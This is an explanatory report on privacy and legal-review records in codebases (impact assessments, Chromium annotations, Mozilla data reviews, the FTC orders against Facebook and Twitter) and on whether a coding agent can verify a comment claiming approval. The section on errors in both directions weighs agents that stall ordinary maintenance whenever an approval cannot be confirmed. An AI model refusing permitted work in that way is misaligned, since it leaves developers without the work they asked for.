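# Compliance and legal-review records in codebases, and whether a coding agent can verify them

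## The four kinds of record and what verifying one would mean

Companies that handle personal data often have to show that someone considered the law before their software went live. They do this with compliance records, meaning any text or data indicating that someone considered, reviewed or met a legal or policy requirement. Some of these records leave signs in a repository, which holds a software project's files and their change history. A programmer who finds a note such as "approved by Legal" can ask a colleague what it refers to, but a coding agent (an AI system that reads, edits and runs code in a repository over many steps with little supervision) usually has only the note. How much the agent can confirm from that note is mostly an open question. Researchers have done little to test agents on legal sign-offs directly, and much of the evidence comes from related problems such as security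 review.

### The records

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a written analysis of how a system handles personal data and of the risks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires its own version, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), before an organisation starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk. A product team typically drafts the assessment with a privacy officer or lawyer, and it is normally kept in a document store or compliance software, separately from the code. Developers mostly see the work that privacy law creates for them. *The whos, whats, and whys of issues related to personal data* (2023) gives the example of a GitHub issue, or ticket, asking a project to comply with the GDPR. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (2024) follows such work through pull requests, the proposed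 changes that developers discuss before merging them. The merged code enters the repository's history and the discussion stays on GitHub, but the assessment, if anyone wrote one, may leave no trace in either place.

Compliance annotations, by contrast, are stored in the repository itself. They are labels, tags or structured fields in or beside the code that state a legal or privacy property of it, and the engineer who writes the code normally writes them too. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has an unusually thorough scheme. Its *Network Traffic Annotations* sets the goal that every function that creates a network request should take an annotation as an argument, filled in with a set list of items. The project enforces this for all web requests and socket writes, except in code that it does not compile on Windows or Linux. Chromium also tells developers that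 an AI agent can help write the annotation, using an instruction file in the repository. It suggests building the feature with a placeholder called MISSING_TRAFFIC_ANNOTATION and replacing it once the change is ready for review. An agent that reads one of these labels may therefore be reading a description that another agent drafted, and the label does not show whether a person checked it carefully.

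A sign-off reference, usually a ticket number or a name, points to an approval that someone recorded elsewhere. Developers put it in a comment, a commit message (the note that accompanies a saved change) or a configuration file. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes its process for producing one. Under Mozilla's *Data Review*, any change to Firefox that adds or expands data collection must be reviewed, and the code-review tool automatically flags changes that touch metrics. In the form-based procedure of Mozilla's *Data Collection*, the developer attaches a completed request form to a ticket in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, and a Data Steward reviews it there. Mozilla may escalate complex requests to its Trust and Legal teams. At the end, the code receives only a few lines in a file called metrics.yaml. The sample entry in Mozilla's *Telemetry*, for a metric that counts resumed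 downloads, has a data_reviews field with the address of a ticket and a data_sensitivity label with the value "interaction".

The last kind of record exists because of a consent order, a settlement with binding duties that an agency issues or a court enters. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) negotiated such orders with Facebook in 2019 and Twitter in 2022. Both require a privacy review, a check of each new or changed product for privacy risk before launch. Company staff write the reports. The order attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* (2019) requires Facebook's reports to go to the chief executive and to the assessor, an outside professional who periodically examines the company's programme. The Twitter order, an exhibit to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), lists fourteen things that the written review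 of a risky product must contain, but none is a file path, commit or version number. Any trace of a review in the repository is therefore there because engineers chose to leave it, most likely as a sign-off reference.

These kinds of record overlap in practice. X Corp. (formerly Twitter) wants the FTC to lift its order, arguing in part that the order's privacy reviews duplicate the GDPR's impact assessments. If so, one document could serve both purposes, and a single ticket number in a code comment could point to it.

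### What a coding agent sees

By default an agent works from the files in the repository, the change history, its instructions, and the output of the tools it runs, such as tests and automatic code checkers. The history normally includes a name, a date and a message for each change. Instructions come from the user and from project files such as Chromium's guide to writing annotations.

The agent does not see the ticket system, the legal department's files or the production data (the real users' records that the running software handles). It also cannot ask the person who wrote the comment. An operator can give it more access, for example by connecting it to the ticket system, and web access may be enough if the tracker is public. But many companies keep their trackers private, and the agent would need a login to open a link to one.

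### The phone-number example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a function and doesn't mention privacy. The function sends users' phone numbers to an advertising audience matcher, which compares them with advertisers' own lists so that advertisers can target the people on both. A comment above the function reads "Privacy review approved, see PRIV-4821". The users may have given their numbers for two-factor login, where they enter a texted code after their password.

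The function, comment and ticket are invented, but the data flow follows conduct that the US government alleged in the Facebook and Twitter cases. One count of the Facebook complaint alleged that Facebook used phone numbers people had provided for two-factor login for advertising. World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order* quotes the passage, which dates the practice to between November 2015 and March 2018 and alleges that Facebook did not effectively disclose it.

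The Twitter allegations are closer still to the example. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), from at least May 2013 until at least September 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then matched this information against lists from advertisers and data brokers. About 2 million users gave a phone number for two-factor login, roughly 37 million gave a number or an email address for password recovery, and 104 million did so when Twitter asked them to re-authenticate, for example after suspicious activity.

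Both companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and X Corp. now disputes the case against Twitter. It blames "back-end engineering decisions that failed to adequately segregate data" and says Twitter never shared the data with advertisers. It also relies on a January 2026 ruling by a California appeal court that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the advertising use. The state's supreme court has since agreed to review that case, but X Corp. says the review covers only whether the plaintiff had standing to sue. The FTC took public comments on the petition until July 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Comment on X Corp. Petition to Set Aside or Modify* (2026).

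X Corp. has an obvious interest in calling the episode an engineering error. But if its account is right, the example is more worrying, because ordinary back-end work would have been enough to misuse the numbers without anyone at Twitter deciding to. People now give that kind of work to coding agents.

### Existence, authenticity, coverage, soundness

To verify the comment above the function, someone would have to answer four questions:

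- Existence: is there a record at all?
- Authenticity: did someone with the authority to approve this issue it?
- Coverage: does it apply to this code as the code now stands?
- Soundness: was the judgement right, and did the company meet any conditions attached to it?

These are separate questions. In a well-run company the answers usually agree, but they can differ at every step.

The first thing to verify is that the record exists. The comment plainly exists, but the record is whatever PRIV-4821 refers to, and a well-formed reference is weak evidence that there is anything there. Mozilla's *Glean Parser* documents an automatic check that rejects a data_reviews field if it is empty or contains only "TODO", and that requires a valid web address. This sensible check catches forgetful developers, but it does not test what the reviewer decided. Mozilla also tells developers to enter the address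 of the ticket for the change itself, which is valid as soon as someone files the ticket, before any Data Steward has looked at it. A different version of the guide has developers wait until the review is complete and then link to the approval, which would be better evidence. In the example, PRIV-4821 could be a real ticket that contains only an unanswered request, or one that the engineer who wrote the function closed without asking anybody. In either case, the record would exist but would not be an authentic approval.

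Suppose a privacy lawyer with the right authority did approve PRIV-4821. She may have approved a function that sent numbers from a marketing sign-up form, and a later developer may have pointed it at the table of account-security numbers. Her approval would be authentic but would not cover the current code. Firefox's files show how hard this can be to detect from the record alone. When developers renew a metric, they add the new approval and keep the old links. A sample entry in Mozilla's guide has three links, and a reader has to open them to find out what each reviewer approved. The agent's own edit can also take the code outside what was approved. If the function is slow because it looks up the origin of each number before sending it, the easiest way to speed it up is to delete the lookup. The unchanged comment, accurate before the edit, would then be wrong.

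An approval can be unsound even when it covers exactly this code. The lawyer may have relied on a mistaken description of where the numbers came from, or misjudged what the login screen told users. Or she may have approved the function on a condition. Both FTC orders give "approved contingent upon safeguards" as an example of an outcome, and a developer could easily shorten that to "approved" in a comment. Checking the condition would often require information outside the code. The Facebook order, for instance, bars the company from using a phone number for advertising if its "source tagging system" identifies the number as one obtained for a security feature before the order took effect. Two numbers can pass through the same line of code and differ only in that tag, which is in the production data.

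Soundness is also the only one of the four questions on which fully informed people may still disagree. The FTC and the California appeal court considered the same conduct by Twitter and reached opposite conclusions about whether Twitter had told users about it. An agent that could read every ticket and legal memo would not have settled that disagreement.

If PRIV-4821 turns out not to exist, there is one less reason to be confident that the function is lawful, but that doesn't show it is unlawful. Companies do lawful things without writing them down, and ticket numbers get lost when a company changes trackers.

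### Why errors in both directions matter

An agent that trusts every such comment will sometimes extend an unlawful use of data. In the example, it would make the matching faster and cheaper, so the company would probably do more of it. In the Twitter complaint, the FTC says that more than 140 million users provided a phone number or email address, which gives an idea of the scale. The agent would also leave a recent, tidy commit, which the next reader might well take as a sign that somebody had checked the function and found it in order.

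Trusting no comment also causes problems, and they would come up much more often. Firefox's rules routinely call for a review link on metrics, so an agent that stopped work whenever it could not confirm the approval behind a link would stall on ordinary maintenance. Developers would soon learn to override it, even when it was right to stop. Refusing every time would also be wrong in the phone-number example. Both FTC orders let the company use a number for advertising if it obtained the number separately from any security feature and in a manner consistent with the order, so the same function can be lawful for one user's number and forbidden for another's.

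## What laws and consent orders require to be written down

If PRIV-4821 is a real ticket, what it shows depends on the rule that made the company open it. A European impact assessment, a California risk assessment and a privacy review under an FTC order have different triggers, contents and signatories, but the rules behind them work in roughly the same way. They require an organisation to consider the risks and write down its reasoning, usually before launch, and they leave the conclusion to the organisation. A complete and genuine record is therefore good evidence that somebody went through the process, but it is not a ruling that the code is lawful.

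### Impact assessments under the GDPR

Article 35 of the GDPR applies to processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Before such processing starts, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must assess its impact. The article names three cases that always need an assessment: automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National data protection authorities publish lists of further cases.

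In other cases, controllers have to judge the risk themselves. EU regulators' guidelines from 2017 list nine warning signs and suggest that two are normally enough to call for an assessment. The phone-number function described earlier would probably show two, because it uses data on a large scale and combines data that people gave for different purposes in a way they might not expect. Neither is obvious from the code, which looks the same whether it serves a hundred users or a hundred million.

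The assessment must contain at least:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned
- the measures the controller plans to take against those risks

The article is about "processing operations", which need not match any unit of software. One assessment may cover a set of similar operations, so a single document could cover dozens of services. One function could also serve several operations that have separate assessments. The controller does not have to list the code involved.

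Many controllers have a data protection officer (DPO), an adviser whom the controller may not instruct on how to do the job. These controllers must seek the officer's advice on the assessment, but they make the decision themselves. The regulators' guidelines expect a controller that rejects the advice to explain why in writing. A comment reading "DPIA done, DPO consulted" could therefore be accurate even if the officer opposed the project.

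Regulators routinely see few of these documents. The controller must consult the data protection authority only if the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot sufficiently reduce. The authority then has up to eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice if it thinks the processing would break the law. If no consultation is required, the controller can keep the assessment in its own files unless the authority asks for it.

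An assessment also does not supply the legal basis, such as consent or a contract, that Article 6 requires for every use of personal data. A use without a legal basis is unlawful even if the controller describes it carefully, rates its risks and lists sensible safeguards. But a company that skips a required assessment breaks the GDPR even if its use of the data was otherwise lawful, and it risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

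The last paragraph of Article 35 is probably the most relevant to an agent that edits code. It requires the controller to review, where necessary, whether the processing still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. The size of a code change has little to do with whether it changes the risk. A team could rewrite the whole phone-number function in another language without needing a new review, but deleting the single line that looks up each number's origin could well require one. The agent would have to recognise which changes affect the risk without seeing the assessment.

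A coding agent will rarely find a data protection impact assessment online, because the GDPR does not generally require controllers to publish one. The regulators' guidelines encourage them to publish at least a summary.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 35 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The changes would replace national lists of operations that do and do not need an assessment with EU-wide lists, and would give controllers a common template and method. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal. A common template would make assessments easier for software to read, if the software had access to them.

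### Assessments in US federal and California law

Section 208 of the US E-Government Act of 2002, which is still in force, requires federal agencies to conduct a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy information technology that handles identifiable information about people. They must also conduct one before starting a new electronic collection of such information from ten or more people. The assessment covers what the agency will collect and why, how it will use, share and secure the information, and what notice and choice people will get. The agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the assessment, and the agency must then make it public "if practicable", though it may withhold material for security reasons or to protect sensitive information.

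An agent working on a federal system with web access therefore has a fair chance of finding the assessment. It would still have to work out whether the document describes the system in the repository and whether the description is current. In its guidance, the White House budget office tells agencies to update an assessment when a system change creates new privacy risks. Section 208 does not apply to private companies such as Facebook or X.

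California's risk-assessment regulations, which took effect on January 1, 2026, apply to private companies covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act. A company must complete an assessment before it begins an activity that presents "significant risk" to privacy. These activities include selling personal information, passing it to others for targeted advertising, processing sensitive information, and using automated technology for important decisions such as hiring or lending. Whether the phone-number function falls within the advertising category may depend on whether the audience matcher belongs to the same company, which the code might not show.

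The California report is more specific than a European one about who approved it. It must give the date of approval and the names and positions of the people who reviewed or approved it, and at least one of them must have a say in whether the processing goes ahead. But the business may leave out lawyers who gave legal advice, so someone checking a comment that reads "approved by Legal" might find no lawyer named in the full report, even if a lawyer had approved the work.

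Businesses must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. For activities that began before 2026 and are still going on, the first assessment is due by the end of 2027. Until then, a missing California assessment is very weak evidence that anything is wrong with long-running code.

An executive directly responsible for the assessments must also attest to the state, under penalty of perjury, that the business conducted them and that the information submitted is true. The attestation for assessments from 2026 and 2027 is due by April 1, 2028. The information submitted is mainly counts and categories. The business hands over the reports themselves only if the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) or the attorney general asks for them. An executive could therefore sign truthfully even if some of the assessments were poorly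 reasoned.

According to *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Blank Rome, CalPrivacy's board has proposed amendments on the browser signals that people use to opt out of data sales. The amendments would also require every business that must complete risk assessments to report metrics, which some businesses must already do.

### What Facebook has to record

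Facebook's duties go further than any of these, because it must do the review even when the risk is low. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the 2019 settlement into effect and lasts at least twenty years. Part VII.E.2 requires a privacy review before the company implements each new or modified product, service or practice that collects, uses or shares personal information. Reviewers must assess the risks, the safeguards, and whether users get sufficient notice and, if necessary, a chance to consent. The company must then document the safeguards and the outcome, for example whether the reviewers approved the product, approved it with conditions, or rejected it.

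The order does not define "modified". A broad reading would require a review for almost any change to a function that handles phone numbers, while a narrow one would require it only for changes that affect users or their data. Facebook has to define which changes count in its own procedures. An agent asked to speed up the function would need those procedures to know whether its edit requires a review, and they may not be in the repository.

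The order also refers to a "decision or recommendation", so reviewers at Facebook could in principle give advice that someone else overrules. Part VII.E.2 requires the review to come before launch, but does not expressly make launch conditional on a favourable outcome. A company that released a product its reviewers had rejected would struggle to defend its privacy programme, since the order separately requires safeguards against material risks. Still, code running in production does not prove that the reviewers approved it.

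If a product presents a material risk, staff must also write a fuller report, the Privacy Review Statement. The order's examples include a completely new product, one directed at minors, and a modified product with a material change in how it collects, uses or shares data. The statement describes the data and its uses, the notice and consent, the risks, and the existing and new safeguards. It must also list other known safeguards that the company rejected, with the reason for each. That last item would be especially useful to an agent. If the statement for the phone-number function recorded that the team had considered removing the origin lookup and kept it for privacy reasons, the agent would know not to delete it.

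Every quarter, Facebook's compliance officers send the chief executive and the assessor a report containing a summary, all of the quarter's Privacy Review Statements, and a list of all privacy decisions made that quarter. The FTC can get a copy on request. The chief executive and the compliance officers must then certify to the FTC that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects and that they know of no material noncompliance that the company has neither corrected nor disclosed. According to the FTC (2019), they personally face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

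These signatures are serious, but the people who sign don't work closely with the code. For the quarterly certification, the order lets the chief executive rely solely on personal knowledge, certifications from knowledgeable staff, summaries of the reviews, and any material issues raised in incident reports. If an engineer mistakenly told a reviewer that the phone numbers came from a marketing form, the error could pass through the review, the summary and the certification without anyone lying.

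The assessor is supposed to catch problems of this kind. Part VIII requires an assessment after the privacy programme's first 180 days and then every two years. The assessor must identify the evidence behind each finding, such as documents, interviews, sampling and testing, and explain why it is sufficient. Part VIII.G adds that no finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by management. An agent that took the comment above the phone-number function as proof of approval would do what this rule forbids the assessor to do.

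Assessors examine a programme by sampling, so a good assessment provides fairly little evidence about any single function. Facebook must give the assessor all relevant material except what it can reasonably claim is legally privileged. It could probably claim privilege over a lawyer's memo explaining why a product is lawful, so even the assessor may be unable to read the advice behind "approved by Legal".

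### How Twitter's order differs

The 2022 Twitter order, which X Corp. attached to its petition, is broadly similar to Facebook's. But it sets lighter duties for low-risk products and requires more detailed reports for risky ones, which changes what an approval would mean.

| | Facebook, 2020 | Twitter, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Before each new or modified product that uses personal information | Privacy review | Risk assessment |
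| Record if there is no material risk | Description, safeguards and outcome | Description, and why there is no material risk |
| Record if there is a material risk | Privacy Review Statement on five subjects, as well as the outcome | Privacy Review on fourteen subjects, including any decision or recommendation |
| Reporting inside the company | Quarterly report on reviews to the chief executive | Written programme to the board or a senior officer each quarter |
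| Certification to the FTC | Quarterly and yearly, by the chief executive and compliance officers | Yearly, by a senior manager or officer |

Under the Twitter order, a low-risk change needs no approval. Staff only have to write down what the product does and why the risk is not material. If an agent finds no sign of a privacy approval in X's code, one innocent explanation is that someone judged the change to be low-risk. The agent would need to see the written reasons to assess that judgement.

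The review that the Twitter order requires for risky products is closer to what someone checking the phone-number function would want. It must describe the context in which users hand over their data (the order's example is "under security settings") and any limits on use that follow from that context, from the notice users saw, or from their consent. A proper review of the function would therefore record where the numbers came from and whether the company could use them for advertising. The agent could compare that with the code if it had the review.

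Employees and contractors who work with the data must also attest in writing that they will not use it outside those limits. One senior officer, or a team of at most five, must be responsible for any decision to use it. Any new method of collecting, using or deleting the data counts as a new or modified product and needs its own review. This gives an engineer at X a little more guidance than the unexplained "modified" in Facebook's order. X's order has no provision for coding agents, and they do not sign attestations. If an agent changes how the function uses phone numbers, the people who assigned and approved the work are presumably responsible.

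### A legal duty that depends on a data tag

The two orders differ most sharply on which phone numbers they cover. Part IV of the Facebook order restricts only the older numbers that the company's source tagging system marks as given for security. The Twitter order covers any phone number or email address that a user gave for account security before the order took effect, whatever the company's database records about it.

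If an old system failed to tag some of the phone numbers that users gave for two-factor login, those numbers would seem to fall outside Part IV of Facebook's order. Using them for advertising could still break other rules, including the order's ban on misrepresenting how the company uses personal information. Twitter would be barred from using the same numbers for advertising even though they were untagged.

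An agent can do somewhat more with the Facebook rule. It can read the function and see whether the code checks the tag before sending a number to the audience matcher. If the check is missing, the agent has a concrete reason to stop and ask. If the check is present, the code applies something close to the legal test, although the agent cannot tell whether the tags in the production data are right. With the Twitter rule, a tag is only evidence of where a number came from, and someone would also have to establish that the tags were complete.

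Short descriptions of the rule lose these details. In its 2019 announcement, the FTC said that Facebook could not use numbers for advertising if it had obtained them for a security feature, but did not mention the tagging system or the cut-off date. That is reasonable in a press release, but a developer summarising the rule in a code comment would probably leave out much the same details, and an agent that followed the comment would apply a different rule from the one in the order. The shortened rule is stricter than the order in this case, but shortening "approved on conditions" to "approved" makes an approval look broader than it was.

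### Where the records have to be kept

None of these laws or orders requires the repository to contain the record or a reference to it. The FTC orders come closest to a general filing rule because they require both companies to create and keep "all records necessary to demonstrate full compliance". That would include the reviews, but the companies may keep them anywhere.

The company also doesn't have to keep these records for as long as it keeps the code. It must create records for twenty years, but it has to keep each one for only five. A function written in 2021 could easily still be running in 2027 with a comment that points to a review the company has since deleted, and the company could still be in full compliance. California's rule fits software better because it requires a business to keep an assessment for as long as the processing continues, or for five years after completing the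 assessment, whichever is longer.

Files in the repository can also become official records if an outside assessor relies on them. Both companies must keep all the materials that went into an outside assessment, so if an assessor used a code annotation or a commit as evidence, the company would have to keep it for five years. An agent that tidied up an old annotation would do little harm, because the change history would still contain the earlier version. But rewriting that history, which developers sometimes do to remove clutter, could destroy the evidence.

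### X Corp.'s petition to end its order

Twitter's order runs until 2042 but may end sooner. On May 15, 2026, X Corp. petitioned the FTC to set it aside, or at least to end it by December 31, 2026, before work starts on another outside assessment. The FTC can reopen an order if changed conditions of fact or law, or the public interest, require it.

Part of the argument is about the cost of complying with the order, which X Corp. puts at nearly $17 million since 2022. Its head of privacy, Joshua Harris, declared about $15.6 million in legal and auditor fees, plus about 13,000 staff hours worth about $1 million. These figures cover all work under the order, including the outside assessments and responses to the FTC's many demands for information. They do not show what the product reviews cost, but the reviews may have been a small part of the total, since staff hours made up only about 6% of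 it.

Opponents consider the total modest. In a letter, Senators Markey, Blumenthal and Wyden calculate that it comes to around $4.25 million a year and compare it with the $44 billion that Elon Musk paid for Twitter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A coalition comment published by Check My Ads (2026), an advertising watchdog, puts the total at roughly 11% of the $150 million penalty that Twitter paid in 2022. Both comparisons show that X Corp. can afford the order, but whether the money is well spent depends largely on whether the order adds anything to the laws that X Corp. already has to follow.

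X Corp. argues that the Twitter order adds very little to what the GDPR already requires. In a footnote to its petition, the company says the GDPR requires an impact assessment "before a new program or service is introduced", and calls the order's privacy reviews duplicative. This overstates Article 35, which requires an assessment only where a high risk is likely. The order requires at least a written explanation for every new or modified product that handles personal information. The GDPR also would not normally apply to a feature that X offers only in the United States.

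X Corp. has a better case for high-risk products available in Europe. Both documents describe the data, its purposes, the risks and the safeguards. California's new regulations strengthen that case because they apply in the United States and require much of the same analysis.

The best reply, from Check My Ads and its allies, is that the general privacy laws do not provide an FTC-approved assessor, direct reporting of data breaches to the FTC, or the threat of contempt proceedings. They add that Ireland's data protection authority has opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train its Grok AI model, so X Corp. can hardly offer its GDPR compliance as a guarantee. The inquiry does not prove a violation, but the point about outside checking is strong, because a privacy review that an independent professional may sample and test is better evidence than an identical document that nobody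 outside the company reads.

The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) asks why X Corp. will not meet the same standard at home if it already follows international rules. This is a weaker reply, because X Corp. is objecting to proving the same thing twice. The agency makes a stronger point when it notes that X Corp. does not propose a less burdensome way to give the FTC that proof and simply asks for the order to end.

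X Corp. also argues that the company that accepted the order no longer exists. The senators answer that the order binds Twitter's "successors and assigns" and that X kept Twitter's users and their data. The petition relies on a 1995 decision in which the FTC released a comics publisher's successor from an old order. According to Check My Ads, the FTC did so because the order was 35 years old and its policy was to retire competition orders after twenty years, not because ownership had changed. If that account is right, the precedent gives little support to a company four years into its order.

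The petition also has supporters. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), a libertarian-leaning advocacy group, backs it on free-speech grounds, and MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that twelve states led by Iowa also back it. Villafranco's *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (2026) describes a comment from his law firm, Kelley Drye, proposing that orders last ten years by default.

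Szóka and Jung (2026) take a middle position in *Comments of TechFreedom*, from a technology policy think tank. They think revising X's order is "probably warranted", but they want the FTC to write general rules for all companies under such orders, including a process for dealing with duties that duplicate existing law. They warn that granting relief one company at a time would let the FTC reward firms it favours. This seems the most sensible proposal, because the duplication problem is not unique to X.

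The FTC (2026) said it would vote on the petition after the comment period ended. News outlets had reported no decision by November. The agency has only two members, and Mondaq's *The FTC’s Two-Commissioner Deadlock’s Impact On Antitrust Policy* explains that a one-to-one vote leaves it unable to act, as happened with a merger in July 2026. A tie on the petition would presumably leave the order in place.

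If the FTC does end the order, it will no longer require X to keep a privacy review from 2024 or show it to an assessor. Comments in X's code that refer to the review will not change, so an agent reading them would have no way to know from the repository that the requirement had ended.

### How many companies have such a duty

There appears to be no published count of the companies that consent orders require to review products for privacy before launch. Meta (formerly Facebook) and X are certainly among them. Meta's order also covers Instagram and WhatsApp, so these two companies alone account for a great deal of code.

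Szóka and Jung write that the other social media platforms all operate under orders similar to X's, and they cite Google's 2011 order and Facebook's earlier order, from 2012. Those two orders are less similar to X's on product launches, because they require a privacy programme that addresses the risks of new products but not a separate record for each product. The FTC has imposed privacy programmes on many other companies, and counting how many have a pre-launch duty would require reading each order.

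Most companies are under no such order, so in most repositories a comment about a privacy review probably refers to a procedure the company designed itself, as Mozilla did. Mozilla publishes its procedure, so an outsider can at least look up what an approval is supposed to involve. If a company keeps its procedure private, an agent may not be able to find out what "approved" was meant to certify, even if it can confirm that somebody gave the approval.

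## What repositories contain, and how well it matches the code

No law or order requires a company to keep its reviews beside the code, so a repository contains compliance records only if developers habitually leave them there or a platform such as Apple's App Store requires them. Researchers have counted pull requests that mention the GDPR and commits that reference a ticket, and they have compared privacy declarations with the data that apps send. But nobody appears to have counted legal approvals or privacy reviews in repositories, so any estimate of how common they are must rely on these related figures.

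### Pull requests that mention the GDPR

The main study is *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance*. The researchers searched GitHub for "GDPR" and collected pull requests from April 2016, when the EU adopted the law, to January 2024. After removing those written by bots, they had 15,731 pull requests from 6,513 repositories. They compared these with an equal number of randomly selected pull requests that did not mention the GDPR, drawn from the same repositories.

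The median number of GDPR pull requests in these repositories was one, and nine in ten repositories had three or fewer. A single repository had 956, about 6% of the pull requests collected. The search only found repositories with at least one match, so the typical open-source project presumably has none.

The GDPR pull requests involved somewhat more work than the others. They added a median of 57 lines, against 19 in the comparison group, and changed four files instead of two. The effect sizes were small, though, with r between 0.03 and 0.14 (zero would mean no difference). The largest was for the time a pull request stayed open, where the median was 418 days for GDPR pull requests and less than two days for the others. Quoting those medians alone would greatly exaggerate how much the GDPR slows developers down, because the study's test statistic implies that a randomly chosen GDPR pull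 request stayed open longer than a randomly chosen other one only about 55% to 59% of the time. Probably both groups contain many pull requests that developers closed within days and many that they left open for a year or more, and the two medians fall on opposite sides of that divide.

A pull request that mentions the GDPR also doesn't show that anyone complied with it. One title in the collection gives the purpose of the change as "avoid lawsuits by mentioning cookies thing". In another pull request, a reviewer asks whether the code will conflict with the GDPR. Both count as GDPR-related, but neither shows that anyone with legal training looked at the code.

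The search also missed relevant pull requests. A developer can build a tool for deleting user accounts without writing "GDPR", and the researchers excluded pull requests that used only the French, German or Dutch abbreviation. When they ran plain keyword searches on GitHub in November 2023, they found about 64,000 pull requests for the GDPR, so the 15,731 they studied are a large sample of GDPR mentions rather than a complete set. The same searches returned about 5,000 for HIPAA (the US health privacy law) and 1,000 for the California Consumer Privacy Act.

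The researchers also surveyed 56 open-source developers, of whom 15 had consulted a legal team about the GDPR. This figure is rough because only 14 of the respondents came from the 333 people the researchers contacted through GitHub, and the other 42 answered calls on Twitter and Reddit. *A First Look at the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (Franke, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 11 of 47 developers had consulted lawyers, but those 47 appear to come from the first two rounds of the same survey, so the second figure adds no independent support.

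Among developers who had worked with lawyers, seven described benefits, such as clearer requirements, and nine complained, mostly about delay and cost. One called the exercise mostly box-ticking. Another said the developers had to change their design many times because the legal team struggled to interpret the GDPR. An approval from such a process could easily refer to a design the team later abandoned.

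Developers without lawyers mostly judged compliance themselves, and one said there was no good way to do it. So if an agent finds a merged pull request with "GDPR compliance" in the title, it most likely means that a developer thought the change was needed. This is useful evidence, but much weaker than a legal approval.

### The missing count of legal approvals

The 2023 study plan *The whos, whats, and whys of issues related to personal data* reported no known earlier research on how people discuss data protection on GitHub. The GDPR study has since filled part of that gap. There still appears to be no published count of impact assessments, legal approvals or privacy reviews in open-source or private repositories.

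The nearest thing to a survey of compliance records is a general inventory of repository files. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (Hora, Montandon and Costa, 2026) listed every file in 10,000 repositories drawn at random from about 116,000 active projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). A LICENSE file, which sets out the terms for reusing the code, appeared in 73.1% of them. A SECURITY.md file, which usually explains how to report a vulnerability, appeared in 13.5%. A CODEOWNERS file, which names the people responsible for reviewing changes to particular parts of the code, appeared in 10.2%.

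The researchers' published rankings include no impact assessments or privacy reviews, but the rankings are short. SECURITY.md came fifth among Markdown documents, so PRIVACY.md could exist in up to 13.5% of repositories without making the list. The researchers have released their data on 10.9 million files, and counting file names like PRIVACY.md or DPIA.md would take little work. That count would miss references such as PRIV-4821, which appear inside files rather than in their names.

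Only one privacy format appears, Apple's privacy manifest, which is in 108 repositories, or 1.1%. Most projects are not Apple apps, so this low share does not show that developers are neglecting the manifest. Instructions for coding agents are far more common in these popular open-source projects, with 9.0% containing a CLAUDE.md file and 8.5% an AGENTS.md file.

Whether developers are prompted to add a file may explain part of this. When someone creates a repository, GitHub suggests adding a README, a LICENSE and a .gitignore file, and these are the three most common files. Developers get no similar prompt to record a privacy review.

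Open-source figures are a poor guide to companies like Meta and X. Many open-source projects are libraries that other organisations build into their own products. The duty to assess the risks normally falls on the organisation that runs the product, not on the volunteers who wrote the library. An agent can therefore infer almost nothing from the absence of an impact assessment in a library's repository. At a company under an FTC order, it could infer only a little more from finding no trace of one.

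The GDPR researchers doubt that their results apply to commercial software. One of the three developers they interviewed before the survey worked at a large corporation and said that access to lawyers was different there. Outsiders have measured almost nothing in private repositories, so comments like "Privacy review approved, see PRIV-4821" could be routine or very rare at large companies.

However, private code contains a lot of open-source code. The GDPR study cites a 2023 survey by the software company Synopsys, which found open-source components in 96% of about 1,700 codebases. Much of what an agent reads at a company will therefore come from projects that never had a privacy reviewer.

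### How often a commit leads to a ticket

If the phone-number function had no comment above it, the agent could still look up the commit that added the call to the audience matcher and check whether its message mentions a ticket. The share of commits that mention any ticket is an upper limit on how often this can lead to a legal-review record. The true rate must be far lower, because most tickets are bug reports and feature requests.

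The share of commits that name a ticket varies widely between projects. In *Traceability in the Wild*, Rath, Rendall and colleagues (2018) studied six open-source projects that kept their code in Git and their tickets in the tracker Jira. Although they chose projects that largely followed the practice of naming tickets, only about 60% of commits named one in the average project. The figure was about 96% in Pig, a data-processing project, and 24% in Maven, a widely used build tool. Across all six projects combined, 48% of commits named no ticket.

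These numbers are old, but later work describes the same problem. In *Do Communities in Developer Interaction Networks align with Subsystem Developer Teams?* (2021), the share of linked commits or tickets ranged from 22% to 93% across ten projects. *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (2026) notes that developers still forget to add the references or add them inconsistently. *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (2026) cites evidence that more experienced developers record ticket numbers more often.

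An agent should therefore compare a commit with the usual practice in that commit's project. Commits without a ticket were normal in Maven but unusual enough in Pig to be worth asking about. The agent can calculate the share of commits without tickets from the project's change history in a few seconds, so this is one of the easier checks to get right.

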